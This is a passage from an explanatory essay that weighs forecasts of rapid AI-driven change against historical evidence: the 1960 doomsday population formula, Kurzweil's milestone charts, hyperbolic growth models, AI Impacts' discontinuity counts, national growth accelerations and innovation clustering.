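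Some of these shared expectations now look less plausible. The AI Futures Project's newer forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is hard to reconcile with the expectation that 2029 would look familiar. Both camps also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The mathematical results reported in November 2026 already make that look doubtful, at least if mathematics counts as science.

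### How Narayanan and Kapoor have answered the events of 2026

In the first half of 2026, several technology companies announced layoffs, and some of their executives attributed the cuts to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in June with *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They found other explanations in every case they examined. The payments company Block, for example, had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure.

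They describe software work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product the engineers can answer for. AI has compressed the middle layer. As evidence, they cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as much code but only 30% more releases. Narayanan puts the middle layer at perhaps a third of the work. In the weak-link formula with σ = 0.5, making that third eight times as productive raises output by 41%, which is similar to the increase in releases.

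That evidence supports the first half of the essay's title better than the second, because it shows only that deciding and delivering have been bottlenecks so far. The "won't" in the title rests on the argument that firms will keep people in charge of both, partly because laws and professional norms can require it. The essay also cites Federal Reserve economists who estimate that AI has slowed the growth of software engineering employment by about three percentage points a year, though employment is still growing.

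In the July talk, Narayanan said people should take recursive self-improvement seriously, but that a company's announcement that its AI had built its own successor could mean very different things. The AI might have tried thousands of small adjustments and kept the ones that worked, as automated systems have done for years. Or it might have replaced the creativity of the worldwide research community. He expects near-term gains mainly in qualities that a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency. Even a superb AI researcher would not shorten a clinical trial that needs thousands of patients and takes 10 to 15 years.

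The next month, he, Kapoor and their colleagues reported an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with thousands of dollars of computing credit and six days to work. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. According to AI as Normal Technology, the agents proposed some impressive directions but abandoned the most ambitious within a day, and finished with more than half their budget for AI models unspent. The experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. The agents' failure to manage time and money also looks like something developers could fix fairly soon.

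These answers all came before METR's October estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic and the November results in mathematics, but neither clearly contradicts them. Narayanan would expect AI to do well in mathematics because a computer can check a formal proof, and he had already allowed that AI could be creative in narrow areas of the subject.

### What would prove this view wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI by late 2035, within a decade of the joint statement. They also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement succeeds, and that any error is likely to be "wholesale" rather than slight. In the July talk, Narayanan defended the framework as applying "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs.

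They have made two narrower predictions about ability. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI clearly outperformed people at either task, that would undermine their belief that human performance in such tasks is already close to the limit, but it would do less damage to their argument about diffusion.

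That argument is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their core thesis, that a long causal chain separates AI's abilities from its effects on society, can seem almost tautological. Change can still be fast if each step in the chain happens quickly, so the testable part is the claim that reorganisation takes decades. They also describe their view as both a prediction and a prescription. If governments follow their advice and slow AI's use, the slow spread will be weak evidence of how fast AI would otherwise have spread.

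The sandwich model allows a check before 2035. If AI takes over deciding and delivering as well as writing code, software releases should start to rise nearly as fast as the volume of code. If that happens across the industry by 2030, Narayanan and Kapoor would find it hard to argue that other professions still have decades to adapt, because they chose software as their leading indicator.

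## The case that turning points are read into the past

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, who dispute how fast AI will change society, some sceptics accuse those who expect a sudden transition of misreading history. They argue that people who search long-run history for a singular moment tend to find one near their own time, either because of how they choose their evidence or because they extend a curve too far. If these sceptics are right, a forecast that singles out 2026 to 2030 may reflect when it was written more than anything special about those years.

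One such forecast has already failed. In 1960, three researchers published a formula under which the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

### The 1960 doomsday equation

The formula comes from Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal Science. Ecologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, suggested that humans might be different because they communicate and cooperate. More people could then mean better technology, better survival and faster growth. In symbols, the growth rate rises with the population *N*:

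growth rate = a₀ × N^(1/k)

Solving this gives a hyperbola, N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, which becomes infinite at the date t₀. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula reproduced the estimates with a typical error of 7%. Because the exponent is almost 1, the population roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves. With 67 years left in 1960, the next doubling should have taken about 33 years, the one after that 17, and so on.

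| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Annual growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% |

For a long time the formula did well. It beat the conventional projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which kept coming out too low, as the economist Javier Birchenall points out in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). Demographers and mathematicians wrote to Science calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), yet textbooks kept citing the formula into the 1980s, usually at face value.

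Accounts differ on when the formula failed. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the divergence to the 1960s. Both can be right, because the first date refers to the size of the population and the second to its growth rate. The growth rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), and then fell, while the formula required it to keep rising. But the population was already above the curve, which took another thirty years to overtake it. Anyone who compared only the totals during those decades would have seen a good fit, even though the growth process had already changed.

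Falling death rates, especially among children, had driven most of the earlier acceleration in population growth, and it ended mainly because that effect ran out. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, explains that once few children died, further falls in child mortality could add little to growth. Parents also began to want fewer children, about two in most of the world. Von Foerster and his colleagues had called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, for instance by taxing large families. Ediev answers that people turned out to limit population growth without having such a mechanism imposed on them.

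### What happened to the date

The choice of day was a joke. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. That margin extends to the middle of 2032. But with about 8 billion people alive and growth below 1% a year, nothing in the data suggests that the population is about to explode.

Von Foerster and colleagues defended their doomsday date by calculating that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his day, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. A date that stays the same as new data arrive is better evidence than one that moves, but they made these calculations with a formula they had already fitted to the later data.

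Later papers have moved the date. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* puts it at 2052, give or take ten years, and *Hominid evolution* (2010) puts it at about 2040. The 2010 paper's curve fits the population up to 2000 well, but it predicts 17 billion people by 2026. A hyperbola with an adjustable date can therefore fit past data closely and still produce a very inaccurate forecast within a generation.

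In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) checks for hyperbolic growth by plotting 1/N instead of N. A hyperbola then becomes a straight line that falls to zero at the critical date. World population fits such a line fairly well from about 1800 to 2000, and the line would reach zero in 2030. After 2000, the points bend away from it.

Yakovenko, a physicist, replaces the infinite population with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026). Yakovenko's data show the slowdown, but the fall comes from his choice of a smoothing function that declines after the peak as quickly as it rose before it. So within 65 years, researchers used nearly the same curve to predict an explosion and a collapse, both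 close to the time of writing.

When the day came, few commentators dismissed the paper as foolish. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, scheduled a "doomsday conference" for it. Birchenall, who had written an essay for Science to mark the occasion, thought the mathematics was sound but that the paper mistakenly treated a passing phase as a law. He calculated that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the preceding millennia would have expected today's population by the year 1000. He likewise warned that AI's present rates of progress could be real and have large consequences without leading to endless acceleration.

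### Why milestone charts produce straight lines

Von Foerster and his colleagues at least counted people. Other forecasters count milestones, events that someone has judged important. The best-known example is "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. For each event, from the origin of life to the personal computer, Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, plots how long ago it happened against how long it took for the next one to arrive. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. He reads the line as evidence that biological evolution and technology belong to a single accelerating process. (His date for the singularity, 2045, comes from trends in computing and not from this chart.)

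The same line can appear when nothing has accelerated. Suppose one important event happened every year for the past 100,000 years. Someone making a list in 2000 can't include them all and knows much more about recent ones, so the list ends up with one event from each tenfold step back in time.

| Years before 2000 | Years until the next listed event | Logarithm of the age | Logarithm of the gap |
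|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 5 | 4.95 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 4 | 3.95 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 3 | 2.95 |
| 100 | 90 | 2 | 1.95 |

The gap between listed events is proportional to their age, so the points lie on a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales, although the true rate was one event a year throughout. The extended line reaches a gap of zero in 2000, the year the person made the list, and someone who made a list the same way in 1500 would have found a singularity in that year.

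The ratio of ten isn't essential. If each listed event is *r* times as old as the next, then

gap = age × (1 − 1/r)

The rate of events is one divided by the gap between them, so it rises in proportion to 1/age. This is a hyperbola with an exponent of exactly 1, and it arises entirely because the list includes fewer events the further back it goes.

Even a careful compiler can produce a list of milestones that cluster towards the present. Agriculture took thousands of years to develop and tends to count as one event, while the telephone, radio, television and computer may each get their own entry. Any short list that includes both the first stars and the computer also has to become denser towards the end. If 28 milestones were spread evenly over the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang, they would come about 500 million years apart, and human history would probably not get one.

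Kurzweil tried to answer this objection by combining 15 lists from different sources, among them the astronomer Carl Sagan and the Encyclopaedia Britannica. Combining lists reduces the effect of individual compilers' quirks but doesn't correct a bias they share, and they all looked back from roughly the same point in time.

Some of the acceleration is surely real. More changed in the twentieth century than in any hundred years of the Stone Age, under any choice of milestones. But a chart of this kind would slope the same way even without any acceleration, so it can't show how strong the acceleration is or when it will reach a limit.

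### The same milestones, read as a slowdown

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned business forecaster, published a set of 28 milestones in 2002, and he says Kurzweil's argument rests on them. He objects that Kurzweil mistook the early part of an S-curve for an unlimited exponential. Modis's own S-curve implies that the rate of change is now about as high as it will ever be, with the next milestones due around 2033 and 2078. In a 2022 article, *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, he argued that an exponential trend would have produced five new milestones since his original study, but that none had appeared.

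That is a fair way to test a trend, but somebody has to decide what counts as a milestone. Modis chose the milestones himself, shortly before chatbots came into wide use, and someone more impressed by AI could easily add one or two. His S-curve also depends on the same 28 events as the exponential. If the gaps between them shrink because of how people choose events, neither curve is much use for predicting the future.

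Two other fitted curves give dates within 2026–2030. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made his own list of turning points, from the first life on Earth to the information revolution. In *The 21st Century Singularity and Its Big History Implications*, published in 2018, the social scientist Andrey Korotayev fitted hyperbolas to Panov's list and Kurzweil's. The singularity falls around 2027 for Panov's list and around 2029 for Kurzweil's, and both exponents are very close to 1.

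Korotayev treats the agreement between Kurzweil's, Panov's and von Foerster's dates as a sign of a real regularity in the growth of complexity on Earth. But a list of events that thins out further back in time would also produce an exponent near 1 by itself. Kurzweil and Panov worked on their lists at about the same time, so even if Panov worked independently, both could have seen the past from the same point in time. Population is better evidence because counting people doesn't require judging which ones are important, but population growth had stopped being hyperbolic decades before Korotayev wrote.

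Korotayev interprets the date as a mathematical inflection point, after which the pace of change gradually slows, as population growth did. He doesn't expect an explosion, so anyone who cites his dates in support of a take-off around 2027 is ignoring his interpretation of them.

### Hyperbolas fitted to world output

Using economic output avoids the need to choose milestones, and its history looks even steeper than that of population. *A Compact Mathematical Model* describes estimates of world output from the year 1 to 1973 with a curve proportional to 1/(t₀ − t)². The square makes sense if population and output per person both grow hyperbolically, since total output is their product. On this curve, output quadruples each time the time left until t₀ halves.

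David Roodman built a more careful version in 2020 for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, and described it in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. The core of such a model is

dY/dt = s × Y^(1+B)

where *Y* is world output. If *B* is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. With *B* = 0.5, for example, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by 41%. Roodman added random shocks, so that the model gives a range of possible futures instead of a single curve. Fitted to estimates going back to 10,000 BCE, it put the median date of the explosion at 2047.

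He took the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than the steady growth of recent decades suggests, not as a literal forecast of infinite output. He also noted that this growth was slower than his model implied.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel replied the same year in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He objects that estimates of output thousands of years ago are mostly guesswork, so a good fit to them proves little. He also argues that growth may have sped up sharply on a few occasions, such as the Industrial Revolution, rather than accelerating continuously. The growth of the world economy has not accelerated since the middle of the twentieth century, when hyperbolic growth should be accelerating fastest.

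Yakovenko's population data partly support him. No single hyperbola fits the whole period; the speed of growth roughly quadrupled around 1700, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. But he also finds growth faster than exponential for thousands of years before that, which is harder to explain if the Industrial Revolution was the only important change.

Garfinkel's alternative doesn't support expecting smooth progress. If a few abrupt transitions have shaped economic history, there could be another, but we couldn't predict its date from the past record.

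### A biased method can still land on a true date

The sceptics' case is limited because people can reach a correct conclusion by a bad method. Many people had wrongly announced a new age before the Industrial Revolution, but someone who therefore dismissed talk of one in Manchester in 1780 would have been wrong.

A biased method can't add much evidence. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance that a real turning point falls within the next few years, and a milestone chart has a 95% chance of showing a turning point if one is coming and an 80% chance if one isn't. If the chart shows one, the forecaster should raise the estimate only to about 12%. If the chart were equally likely to show one either way, the estimate should stay at 10%.

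Von Foerster's mechanism could be right even though his forecast failed. Ediev thinks the close fit may reflect a real feedback, in which more people produced more knowledge, which allowed more people to survive. Alexander (2019) argues that the feedback broke when population growth slowed, and that AI might restore it by turning money into researchers. That would be a reason to expect acceleration that doesn't depend on fitting a curve to ancient data.

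The complaint about milestones doesn't apply to most of the AI evidence either. METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index come from testing successive models, so nobody has to decide which historical events matter. The ten-day run of results that VentureBeat cited is much closer to a milestone list, with entries only days old.

Even a measured series can stop following a curve that once fit it well, as world population did when the conditions behind its growth changed. The same could happen to the hyperbola that Epoch AI fits to AI scores, or to a plain exponential. A formal test for a break in the series may establish that progress has sped up, but how long it stays faster depends on what is driving it.

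## How often technologies and economies have jumped

A forecaster who distrusts fitted curves can count past cases instead. The more rarely trends have jumped, the more evidence a forecast of a jump before 2030 needs. The research group AI Impacts made such a count for technologies in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it last revised substantially in 2020. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, was one of its four main authors.

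### Measuring a jump in years of progress

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years early the progress arrived:

size of jump = (new value − last value) / past yearly rate − years since the last value

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation works with logarithms. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a century without progress followed by a century's worth of progress in one step doesn't count as a jump.

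The researchers call a jump of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least 100 years "large". They call a jump "robust" if they judge that it clearly departs from a well-established trend, so a huge jump in a noisy or patchy series may not qualify.

A study of 38 trends in 21 areas, from the size of ships to the strength of chess programs, found at least one substantial jump in 20 trends and at least one large jump in 15. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a new kind of superconductor.

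Nuclear weapons made one of the largest jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice. The bombs of 1945 had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, which AI Impacts counts as some 7,000 years of progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists possible reasons, including a newly discovered source of energy, enormous spending and a chain reaction that needs a critical mass. But it reports no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

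The transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner, which put them 351 years ahead of one of AI Impacts' trends. But aircraft had been getting faster for 16 years. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first plane could have crossed the ocean at its top speed in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Planes couldn't affect the trend until they could fly some 1,600 miles without landing, so the first nonstop crossing reflected years of improvement in speed all at once. AI could produce a similar jump in any job where a system that works only most of the time is useless.

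Penicillin, by contrast, did not bring even ten years' worth of progress at once in reducing American deaths from syphilis. The steepest fall in deaths began slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely, and an earlier drug already worked, though it was very unpleasant to take. The two AI trends in the study were also smooth. AlexNet, a celebrated image-recognition network from 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, and chess programs improved so steadily that a point four years ahead of trend stands out.

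### Why the result is an upper bound

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one jump that was both large and robust. AI Impacts (2019) calls this a "loose upper bound" on how common jumps are in similar trends, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for good ones, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. However, they studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them, which would make the share too low.

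The size of a jump also depends on what the researchers assume would have happened without it. The Great Eastern, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which puts it some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been following a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early. (Nobody seems to have built a larger ship for another forty years, so this hyperbola failed too.)

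### A broader list, and a dispute about what to measure

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by using a list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's pages on the history of technology, including candles, condoms, roller coasters and rockets. He judged that 19 had shown a discontinuity, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps "big", which is 24% of the 50 technologies. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%, and he rounded this up to about 10%.

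This list is fairer, but its measurements are weaker because Sempere mostly read the Wikipedia article on each technology and used his judgement. He admits that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them.

Other forecasters disputed several of Sempere's verdicts, often because they would have measured something different. Sempere counted petroleum as a big jump because its use took off from about 1850. One critic replied that the use of any better fuel will shoot up when it replaces a worse one, and that the test should be whether people's ability to heat their homes or travel long distances jumped. Sempere also listed the transistor as a possible big jump, because a 1959 design made integrated circuits possible. Another critic pointed out that the number of computations a dollar could buy had grown at almost the same rate before and after that design.

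They also disagreed about whether GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was a jump. Some said it wasn't, because it predicted text roughly as accurately as one would have expected from earlier models. Others answered that a jump in reasoning or in writing code could matter a great deal even if prediction had improved smoothly.

The most radical objection was that anyone with enough archives and hindsight can find a smooth series behind any event, even a pandemic. On this view, forecasters should ask whether the change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. Europeans built larger ships gradually, but their arrival was still sudden for the Aztecs. This is a good reason not to be reassured by a smooth benchmark chart. But defining suddenness this way would make a base rate almost impossible to calculate, because every invention is sudden to someone who wasn't following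 its development.

### Turning the count into a probability

If jumps happen at an average rate of *r* per trend per year, independently of one another, the chance of at least one in the next five years is

1 − exp(−5r)

AI Impacts' trends averaged 0.001 large, robust jumps per year, which gives a five-year chance of 0.5%. Trends that had jumped at least once averaged 0.002, which gives 1%. Dividing the total number of jumps by the total years across all trends gives a lower rate of about 0.0002 per year, or 0.1% over five years. If this rate counts the same 14 jumps (some of the ten events caused jumps in more than one trend), the trends cover about 70,000 years in total. Many of those years are ancient and poorly recorded, so the 0.1% is probably too low for a modern technology.

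Sempere's estimates give the same rate. Among technologies that had a big jump, the jump came an average of 88 years after 1750, or after the technology began if that was later. That is a chance of roughly 1% a year. Multiplying it by his 10% estimate of the chance that a technology ever has a large, robust jump gives 0.1% a year. The agreement depends on his guess about how many of his jumps AI Impacts would accept, so it is less impressive than it looks.

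For AI, Sempere raised the two figures to 30% and to 2% a year, though he said the increases weren't principled. The five-year chance is then 0.3 × (1 − exp(−0.1)), or 2.9%.

These are the chances for a single trend. Someone who watches 100 independent trends, each with a rate of 0.001 jumps per year, has a 39% chance of seeing at least one jump within five years. So a prediction that some technology will jump before 2030 is much more likely to be right than a prediction that AI will. Anyone who chooses the metric afterwards also has a good chance of finding a jump.

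### Countries that suddenly grew faster

Jumps look far more common in national economic growth. In *Growth Accelerations*, Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2005) searched for countries whose growth in income per person rose by at least two percentage points, averaged at least 3.5% a year over the following eight years, and took income above its previous peak. The last condition excludes countries that were merely recovering from a slump.

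They found 83 such episodes between 1957 and 1992, out of 2,998 country-years in which one could have started. That is a rate of 2.8% a year, which gives a 13% chance for a given country over five years and about 25% over a decade. Growth rose by an average of 4.7 percentage points, slightly more than the 4.2-point gap between ARK Invest's forecast for world growth and the IMF's.

Growth accelerations were hard to predict. Hausmann and his colleagues built a statistical model from changes in export prices, political regimes and economic policy. It gave the accelerations that did happen an average probability of only about 10%, even though they had fitted it to those same events. More than 85% of accelerations did not follow a major economic liberalisation, and most liberalisations did not lead to an acceleration. It is therefore hard to predict when a take-off will start, but the lack of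 an obvious cause is also only weak evidence against one.

The number of episodes depends heavily on how long growth must stay high. Requiring only five years raises it from 83 to 125, while requiring ten lowers it to 37. Hausmann and his colleagues could follow 69 of the episodes for longer. Over the following decade, growth stayed above 2% a year in 37 of those and dropped below that in the other 32. Income per person shrank in half of those 32.

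The list also includes episodes that no one would call a phase transition. The United States qualifies in 1961, when growth rose from 0.9% to 3.9%, and Denmark in 1957, when growth rose from 1.8% to 5.3%. But an economy can speed up for eight years without leaving its long-run path. A trend line through Denmark's income per person from 1890 to 1901 predicts its income per person in 2003 to within 3%.

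Poor countries can grow quickly by adopting methods that richer ones already use, but the world as a whole has no richer economy to copy. In Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik's 2004 draft of *Growth Accelerations*, the yearly chance of an acceleration falls from 3.4% in the poorest quarter of the sample to 2% in the richest. Countries also accelerated in different years, so their accelerations partly averaged out in the world total.

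### Two changes of growth mode in two million years

There are very few cases to count for the world economy. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson models two million years of world output as three periods of roughly steady exponential growth. The figures below come from his preferred version of the model.

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Doublings of world output |
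|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 so far |

In Hanson's account, many activities grow faster than the economy around them, but they nearly always slow down as they reach its limits. Very rarely, one changes the economy so deeply that everything else starts to grow at its pace. The transition to farming was sharp because farming largely replaced hunting, while the transition to industry was gradual because industry complemented farming. In his model, the industrial transition was still under way around 2000, when output was doubling about every 15 years and had not yet reached the eventual rate of doubling every 6.3 years.

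If the next mode speeds up growth by as much as the earlier ones did, output would double about every one to two weeks. Hanson calls the implications "fantastic", and an extrapolation from two transitions is weak evidence. When he tested his model using data only up to 1900, it predicted the new growth rate almost exactly but put the arrival of the industrial mode at about 2060 instead of 2020. A forecast about 2026–2030 depends on getting the date right. One of his methods for dating the next transition gave 1976 and 1996, which had both passed without one.

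The estimated probability of another transition depends heavily on whether a forecaster measures history in years or in doublings of the economy. Two transitions in two million years is one per million years, or a chance of 1 in 200,000 in any five-year period. But if the chance of a transition depends on how much the economy grows, doublings are a better unit. The economy has doubled about 26 times over the same history, which gives 0.078 transitions per doubling. At 3% growth, the economy doubles in about 23 years, so five years contain 0.22 of a doubling and the chance of a transition is 1.7%, more than 3,000 times the estimate based on years.

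Whether a forecaster finds a transition also depends on when the data start. Open Philanthropy describes growth as having risen greatly over 10,000 years but stayed roughly constant since about 1900, so a forecaster whose data start in 1900 will find no transition.

Even the transition that everyone counts has become less abrupt under closer study. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's estimates, from the 1960s, showed British growth rising sharply in the late eighteenth century. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later revised the figures and found a much gentler rise. Much of the difference came from how much weight the estimates gave to cotton, which was growing far faster than most of the economy. Suppose cotton output grows by 8% a year and everything else by 1%. If cotton makes up 20% of the economy, total growth is 2.4%. If it makes up 8%, total growth is about 1.6%. (These numbers are made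 up.)

Crafts and Harley's revision is consistent with the Industrial Revolution being important. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* still finds that growth rose over the surrounding centuries. But one industry can change suddenly while the national economy changes slowly. However quickly the AI industry expands, AI's effect on measured growth will likewise depend on how large a share of output it reaches.

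### How the answer depends on the comparison

All of these counts could serve as a base rate for 2026–2030, and they give very different answers.

| Reference class | What counts as a jump | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|
| World economy, counted by years | A new growth mode | 0.0005% |
| AI Impacts' trends, all years added together | At least 100 years of progress at once | 0.1% |
| AI Impacts' trends, averaged | At least 100 years of progress at once | 0.5% |
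| World economy, counted by doublings | A new growth mode | 1.7% |
| Sempere's adjusted guess for AI | At least 100 years of progress at once | 2.9% |
| Richest quarter of countries, 1957–1992 | Eight years of much faster growth | 10% |
| All countries, 1957–1992 | Eight years of much faster growth | 13% |

Part of the spread in these estimates comes from different definitions of a jump. But even with one definition, forecasters have to choose which past cases resemble AI (the reference class problem), and they can't settle that by counting jumps.

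Better AI may help researchers build better AI, and this is the feature of AI that matters most to the AI Futures Project. Technology trends such as bridge length leave it out, because a longer bridge doesn't help engineers design the next one. Some of Sempere's critics thought his rate was too high for AI because so many people have worked on it for so long that they have probably found most of the easy improvements. They also noted that a 24% chance of a jump at some point in a technology's history implies a much smaller chance at any particular moment, such as when AI first matches human intelligence.

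AI Impacts' definition is also extremely hard to meet for a technology that is already improving quickly. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months between GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even a "substantial" jump requires ten years of progress at once, which at that rate is 17 doublings. A single new model would have had to go from 50-minute tasks to tasks that take a skilled person more than 50 years of full-time work. AI could therefore transform programming within a few years without making a jump that meets this definition.

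The forecasts for 2026–2030 mostly predict a structural break, meaning a lasting change of pace, and breaks may be more common. Grace noticed that the rate of progress changed fairly sharply in 15 of the 38 trends. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. In 14 of the 15 trends, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity, so a jump may be a sign of faster progress to come. Grace calls this a quick observation that someone should check, and the researchers chose the trends because they looked likely to jump.

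The national accelerations are about as large as the one ARK forecasts, but they don't distinguish catching up from inventing something new. Hanson's growth modes cover the whole world, as ARK's forecast does, but each was more than a hundred times faster than the last, while ARK predicts that growth will little more than double. A reasonable starting point for ARK's forecast is therefore probably above the 1.7% for a new growth mode and below the 10% for rich countries, though nobody has a sample of world economies from which to calculate it.

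The lower a forecaster's starting probability of a transition, the stronger the evidence about AI has to be. To reach even odds, a forecaster who starts at 13% needs evidence that is about seven times as likely if a transition is coming as if it isn't. One who starts at 1.7% needs evidence that is 58 times as likely, and one who starts at 0.5% needs evidence that is about 200 times as likely.

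## Whether separate technologies reach thresholds together

A forecaster who knows how often one technology advances suddenly still can't tell from that how often several do so at once. ARK Invest's forecast depends on several technologies maturing within the same few years. That would be a coincidence if each developed on its own schedule, but it could be quite likely if something sped them all up. Economists have argued since the 1930s about whether major innovations arrived together in the past.

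### The argument over innovation clusters

In his 1939 book *Business Cycles*, the economist Joseph Schumpeter described capitalist growth as a series of waves, each lasting about fifty years and driven by new industries such as railways. Simon Kuznets, reviewing the book, objected that this seemed to require radical innovations to come in bunches, and that Schumpeter hadn't shown they did.

Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, doubts that Schumpeter ever claimed that unrelated radical innovations appear together. A radical innovation can set off a swarm of imitations and improvements without any unrelated innovation appearing at the same time. The distinction matters for 2026–2030 because better AI leading to better AI products is a swarm of this kind, whereas fusion power and gene therapy maturing in the same year would be unrelated innovations arriving together.

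In 1975, Gerhard Mensch made the stronger claim that "basic innovations", the ones that start new industries, cluster during depressions. He listed these innovations and found clusters in the 1880s and 1930s. He reasoned that firms neglect risky ideas while their existing products make money, and turn to them only when profits collapse.

Clark, Freeman and Soete criticized Mensch's data in 1981. He had relied on a book of case studies that its compilers never intended as a representative sample and that focused more on inventions than on their first commercial use. They also questioned how he had selected and dated his cases. Dating is a serious problem because moving a few innovations by five years can create or remove a cluster.

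Kleinknecht (1987), in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, accepted part of this criticism. Mensch's list had missed many innovations from the early years of recoveries, so Kleinknecht replaced the narrow clusters with broad waves. He combined three lists of basic innovations, counting an innovation three times if all three compilers had included it, and compared the yearly average in busy and quiet periods. He also tested the lists separately. The one by Haustein and Neuwirth gives these averages:

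| Period | Basic innovations per year |
|---|---|
| 1861–1881 | 0.86 |
| 1881–1901 | 1.76 |
| 1901–1927 | 0.81 |
| 1927–1962 | 1.44 |
| 1962–1972 | 1.27 |

Kleinknecht used a t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with how much the individual years vary. Every change in this table except the last was bigger than chance would usually produce. He found little sign of waves before the middle of the nineteenth century.

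The result depends on where the periods begin and end. Kleinknecht set them about 12 years ahead of the economic waves he had identified in earlier work, though he reports that 10 or 15 years produced much the same result. Solomos Solomou had applied Mensch's periods to another of the lists and found an almost perfectly random pattern. Silverberg points out that dividing a series this way may just select the stretches that happened to be busy or quiet.

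### What a random process looks like

Suppose innovations arrive independently of one another, at a steady average of μ per year. Statisticians call this a Poisson process, and the chance of exactly *j* innovations in a given year is

e^(−μ) × μ^j / j!

If innovations occur at random, at an average of one a year, 37% of years have none, 37% have one, 18% have two and 8% have three or more. Over 200 years there is an 83% chance that at least one calendar decade has 15 or more innovations, and a 75% chance that at least one has five or fewer. Chance alone can therefore make one decade three times as inventive as another, a difference that a historian would be tempted to explain by other causes.

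In a Poisson process, 63% of the gaps between events are shorter than the average gap, and a few very long ones make up the difference. So events bunch together and then stop for a while, even though no event influences the next.

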